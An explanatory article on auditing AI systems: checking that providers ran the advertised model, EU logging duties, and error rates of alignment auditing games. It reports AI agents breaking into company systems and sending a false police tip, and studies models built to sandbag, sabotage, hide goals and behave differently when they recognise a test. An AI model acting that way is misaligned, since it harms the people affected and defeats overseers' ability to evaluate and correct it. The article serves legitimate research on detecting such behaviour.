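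An auditor can replay an output exactly if the provider produced the original in a deterministic mode. Otherwise, the auditor would need to know how the server grouped the request with other people's requests at every step. Deterministic modes can slow a server, which has given providers a reason not to use them. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed a deterministic output cut the speed of a whole batch of 11 requests by 56%.

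### Checking that the provider ran the named model

A customer may only want to know whether the provider ran the model it advertised. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without anyone noticing, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times or rounding the weights more coarsely. Checks for such changes fall into three groups, and most tolerate small numerical differences.

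The first method is to compare outputs statistically. This is the only kind of method reviewed in *From Models to Services* (2026) that a customer can use without the provider's help. The review cites a test that used about ten samples per prompt and detected a range of model changes, with a median success rate of 77.4%.

Honest providers also use different temperatures and hidden instructions, which can look like a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The auditor runs the claimed model over each reply and measures how surprising the model finds the text, where the surprise of a token with probability p is −log p. Each reply gets the score

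z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(expected variance).

If a reply's total surprise is 54 and the model's expected surprise is 30 with a variance of 36, the reply's z-score is (54 − 30)/√36, or 4. The auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the z-scores average about zero, which accounts for most legitimate differences in settings. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with the count that legitimate settings produce.

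When providers replaced a tenth of the replies, this test usually detected it (the table below gives the rates). It failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. In the same study, two older tests, including an adapted version of the one with the 77.4% success rate, detected none of the 10% substitutions when they had to accept the same range of legitimate settings.

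These tests need the claimed model's weights, so they don't work for most leading commercial models. *KBF* (2026) avoids this by comparing a reseller with the developer's official service. It uses questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, chosen because the model answers them consistently and, where possible, a cheaper model answers differently. It caught all 155 substitutions tested and wrongly flagged none of the 16 services that ran the claimed model. With only 16 such services, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 17%. The method also assumes that the official service runs the claimed model.

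The second group of checks needs some cooperation from the provider. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider uses a known random seed. The checker runs the model once over the finished text, works out which token it would have picked at each position, and measures the gap between that token's total and the returned token's total. In the earlier example at temperature 0.5, "1993" had a total of 6.1 and "1994" had 5.75, so the gap is zero if the provider returned "1993" and 0.35 if it returned "1994". Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, so a high average gap is suspicious.

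Karvonen and colleagues also compare activations directly. The provider compresses the thousands of numbers at a word position into a few, using a random projection that the checker can repeat, and sends this fingerprint with the text. Fingerprints detect changes from far fewer tokens, but a match confirms only the model's activations for the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could write any text, run the real model over it and send a genuine fingerprint. The seed method would catch this, because the text would not match the tokens the seed produces. Both methods require access to the model's weights.

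The third option is a cryptographic proof. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that makes any later change to the weights detectable. It then expresses the whole computation as equations between whole numbers and proves that they hold. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one of the main tools, the sumcheck protocol, which can confirm a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. The checker sends a random number in each round, and a provider that claims a false total will almost certainly give an inconsistent reply in at least one of them.

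In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system needed nearly 15 minutes for a 2,048-token run of a 13-billion-weight model on older hardware.

| Method | What the checker needs | Error rates | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison (*API-TAIL*) | 200 replies and the weights | At most 6.9% false alarms; caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | Under $0.16 in charges and 2–8 GPU minutes |
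| Shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | About 300 tokens, the seed and the weights | Over 0.999 for spotting weights rounded to 4 bits | One pass over the text |
| Activation fingerprints (Karvonen and colleagues) | 2 tokens, their fingerprints and the weights | Over 0.999 for the same change | One pass over the text; about 0.3–7 bytes per token to catch a subtler change |
| Cryptographic proof (Solberg) | The proof and the commitment | About 1 chance in 10³¹ that a false proof passes, per attempt | 41–50 times the original computation |

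The scores of 0.999 are on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with false alarms held to 1%.

The proof has by far the lowest error rate, but it applies to a slightly different model. Solberg had to replace the usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and the modified model agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve this modified version to customers. Solberg's proofs also leak information about the weights, so they suit open models. FlashProve, a similar system from Anthropic, hides the weights, but according to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a standard server takes to process the same text.

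Song's own system checks random samples of the ordinary computation, which avoids the whole-number version and keeps hidden instructions secret. Sampling saves resources but gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings can lower that limit to a tenth, but proofs then take about 6.6 times the resources.

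*IMMACULATE* (2026) also relies on random checks. The provider stores the model's scores for each token choice and sends the user a commitment to them with each reply. Storing the scores takes about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models. If an auditor later selects that reply for checking, the provider cannot invent new scores to fit the reply.

### What the EU AI Act requires providers to log

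All of these checks need records, and EU law will require them for some systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works once it is in use.

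The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that supply or use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

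Even then, a compliant log may not be enough to replay the computation. Article 12 does not mention random seeds, server software or the version of the weights. A bank could record every loan application and decision and still be unable to reproduce a refusal. Most chatbot conversations, including the one about Andorra, fall outside the rules for high-risk systems.

### What a perfect replay leaves unexplained

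Suppose the bank does keep everything, and an auditor reruns the model and gets the same refusal, word for word. The auditor has confirmed that this computation produced this output, but still doesn't know whether the applicant's income or postcode made the difference. Repeating the run would only produce the same refusal. A replay also doesn't check whether the inputs are accurate. Song notes that a proof does not cover the truth of what a tool returned, so the proof would still be valid if a credit agency's database contained an error.

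The auditor can still look for the reasons for the decision by varying the postcode. If the system is deterministic, any change in the decision must come from the postcode, whereas on an ordinary server it might come from rounding, and the auditor would need many runs to tell.

*Suspicious Minds*, by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) in the law and security publication Lawfare, argues that AI systems whose reasoning nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. It begins with incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

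Full logs could show every command that these agents ran. But courts often have to decide whether someone caused harm deliberately, carelessly or by accident, and what the people responsible could have foreseen. Readable reasoning would give investigators some evidence about what an agent was trying to do and what its developer could have noticed. Without it, they would have to infer both from the agent's actions.

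The argument is weaker where the law holds a company liable regardless of fault, because a log linking the harm to the company's agent may be enough. Readable reasoning can also mislead a court, since models often leave out what influenced them, as the hint tests showed. An investigator would do better to keep both the reasoning and the means to replay it, and then rerun the model after changing the parts of the input that are missing from the reasoning.

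## Measuring how often an audit is wrong

An investigator who reruns a model on changed inputs can still draw the wrong conclusion. To measure how often an audit method fails, researchers need models for which they already know the right answer. They make such models by training in a fact or behaviour, called a planted property. A second group, which does not know which models have the property, then audits them. Researchers call this an auditing game, played by a red team that plants the property and a blue team that looks for it. The results give two rates:

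hit rate = (models with the property that the audit flags) / (all models with the property)

false alarm rate = (models without the property that the audit flags) / (all models without it).

### Anthropic's hidden-goal game

In 2025 Anthropic had four teams look for a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret, and three of them found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The exercise also included no benign models, so it could not measure false alarms.

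Because people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, Anthropic's researchers gave the same challenge to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, often because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to success, but few outside auditors have access to a model's training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on a new one.

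### AISI's sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at AISI that included benign models. The red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they scored worse on some tests than they could. A password restored their full ability so that the researchers could confirm the sandbagging. The other three were benign, but two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

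The blue team had the models' weights and, for comparison, a small model it knew to be benign. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running probes, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, flagged all three benign models, and concluded that the other sandbagger was the only model fit to deploy. One of the benign models was a copy of the team's trusted model, padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected a model that size to perform better, so the model's ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

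In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test and looked for a large improvement. The team correctly identified the sandbagger it had missed earlier and one benign model, but it now missed the other sandbagger, so it classified only two of the five models correctly. It had run out of time to try the method on the one test where that model sandbagged.

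| What the method uses | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Reading transcripts; varying the prompt; having the model write the user's messages | Unreliable |
| Activations or weights | Probes for deception; probes for sandbagging; adding noise to the weights; splitting activations into readable features | Some useful signals, but prone to false alarms |
| Further training | Training on the same test; on a different test; on complying with requests the model would refuse | The first restored both sandbaggers' performance, the second only one's, and the third neither's |

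The team tried the deception probes before learning the answers but tried the other three methods in the middle row only afterwards, so the results for those three are weaker evidence. Training on the same test is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because it also raised a benign model's score on one test by 10 percentage points.

The blue team did much better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, catching one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and raising no false alarms. The error rates therefore depend heavily on the models in the game, and Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate them.

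### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of models to compare tools more systematically. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, in four ways, which produced 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

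With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confessing. A tool that steered the target towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have.

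The agent often used its tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue plain text but had to write the openings itself, it never tried to. Poor tool use may be one reason activations looked less useful here than in AISI's game. The planted properties also differed. Many of the AuditBench behaviours show up in a model's replies once the auditor finds the right prompt, whereas a sandbagger's wrong answers can look like ordinary mistakes.

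Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures only how often the agent finds it. The agent could also make nine wrong guesses about a model without penalty. If an auditor reported ten suspicions to a developer and nine were false, the developer would soon stop listening.

### A game with people and agents

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two benign models. An AI agent tested all five, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the results and classified every model correctly.

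The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it was hard to find among thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result covers only the easier cases.

| Game | Models with the property | Hits | Benign models | False alarms |
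|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden goal | 1 | 3 of 4 teams | 0 | Not measured |
| AISI, trial | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| AISI, first phase | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AISI, second phase | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| AuditBench, chat only | 56 | 35.5% of runs | 0 | Not measured |
| Anthropic, saboteurs | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

### Why most flags can be wrong

In these games, at least 40% of the models had the planted property. Outside a game, the property may be rare, and then even a good test produces mostly false alarms. If b is the share of models with the property (the base rate), s the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

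bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 5% of models have the property, and a test flags 85% of those models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 2,000 models, 100 have the property and the test flags 85 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 1,900. Only 85 of the 275 flags are right, or about 31%. If half of all models had the property, about 89% of the same test's flags would be right.

The test is still useful. A flag raises the probability that a model has the property from 5% to 31%, which may justify a closer look, and a clean result lowers it to under 1%. But a developer who withdrew every flagged model would be wrong about more than two-thirds of them.

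Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the cases an audit still misses. A perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct flags only to 34%, while a false alarm rate of 1% would raise it to 82%. Such a low rate is hard to measure. The researcher in the saboteur game wrongly flagged neither of two benign models, but someone with a false alarm rate of 78% would also clear both about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 tests on benign models without a false alarm.

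### Tests that fail together

An auditor could reduce false alarms by requiring two tests to agree. Suppose a second test has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It would also flag about 72 of the 85 models that the first test correctly flagged, but only 19 of the 190 false alarms. About 79% of the models that both tests flagged would then have the property.

This calculation fails if the tests share a weakness. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 43% of the joint flags would be right. If the two tests always flagged the same models, the figure would still be 31%, the same as for one test. Two tests that each miss 15% of models with the property would both miss only about 2% of them if their errors were independent, but 15% if they missed the same models.

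In AISI's game, the benign models' odd habits made their transcripts look suspicious, and their double negatives also set off the deception probes. A team that treated the two results as independent evidence would have become more confident in a false alarm.

Researchers can measure how much two tests' errors overlap by running both on the same benign models and counting how often both are wrong. Jordan Taylor, who worked on AISI's game, says that finding out which monitoring methods are likely to fail together is among the research he most wants to see. An auditor should not multiply two tests' error rates until someone has measured this overlap.

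### Are planted properties realistic?

Planted properties may be easier to find than natural ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 test models with their versions before the planting. The average difference in activations over the first few words of unrelated web text revealed what the training had been about. An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. An auditor without the earlier version could not make this comparison, but the same traces may help other tools.

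An audit's success rate also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. In AuditBench, average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for one way of training the models to 22.2% for another, with the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which training method produces behaviours most like those that arise by accident, so a hit rate from one kind of test model could badly mislead an auditor.

Planted properties could also be harder to find than real ones. According to UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to sandbag, and an auditor might be able to detect that reasoning. AISI's test models didn't need to reason this way because they were trained directly to sandbag. But a model with its own goals might resist attempts to draw out its full ability, which the test models did not do.

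### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

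The scores measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. Asking could also make a model more likely to suspect a test, and Li and colleagues did not check whether the models answered honestly. The choice of real conversations also affected the results, as differences between the models that wrote the transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed.

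Recognising a test harms an audit only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. The paper itself uses a test model with a planted marker that shows when the model has recognised a test, even if its written reasoning does not mention it.

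*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. If such recognition changes a model's behaviour, all behavioural tests share this weakness, and running more of them will not help much. Access to activations may help evaluators avoid this problem. The same paper describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently under test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users.

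### How long an error rate stays valid

An error rate measured on today's models may not hold for the next generation. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) concludes that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities.

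UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing oversight methods largely work well on current systems. They work because models reason in readable text, have limited ability to game evaluations, and represent concepts in ways people can interpret. The researchers identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and judged that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss. Developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

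These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether models will come to do all their reasoning internally and whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving produce meaningful evidence. Later reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor are consistent with the general warning.

AISI's researchers recommend that developers state which properties their safety arguments depend on and forecast how long those properties will last. An auditor would therefore need to measure error rates again whenever a developer changes how it trains or builds its models.

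### Reviewing the tools themselves

Audits that use interpretability tools also depend on research that may be wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that contradicted each other on how the same kind of small network performs a mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed.

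In June 2026, they proposed to keep reviewing such claims after publication. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a shared platform. Today these are often lost in chat servers and social media threads. The community would turn the lessons into short guidelines, such as running a method on a random network or reporting the cases where it fails, and anyone could challenge and revise them. Biologists already have a comparable standard for reporting experiments that measure gene activity.

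The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one of them proved wrong, the platform would warn everyone following the claims built on it. This could help with tests that fail together, because an auditor could see that two methods relied on the same assumption before treating their results as separate evidence.

One objection is that standards could hold back a young field. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal, and that passing them should never count as proof that a study is right. The platform also needs many active users, which it does not yet have. Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, and the proposed remedy, a public record of each person's reviews and replications, is untested.
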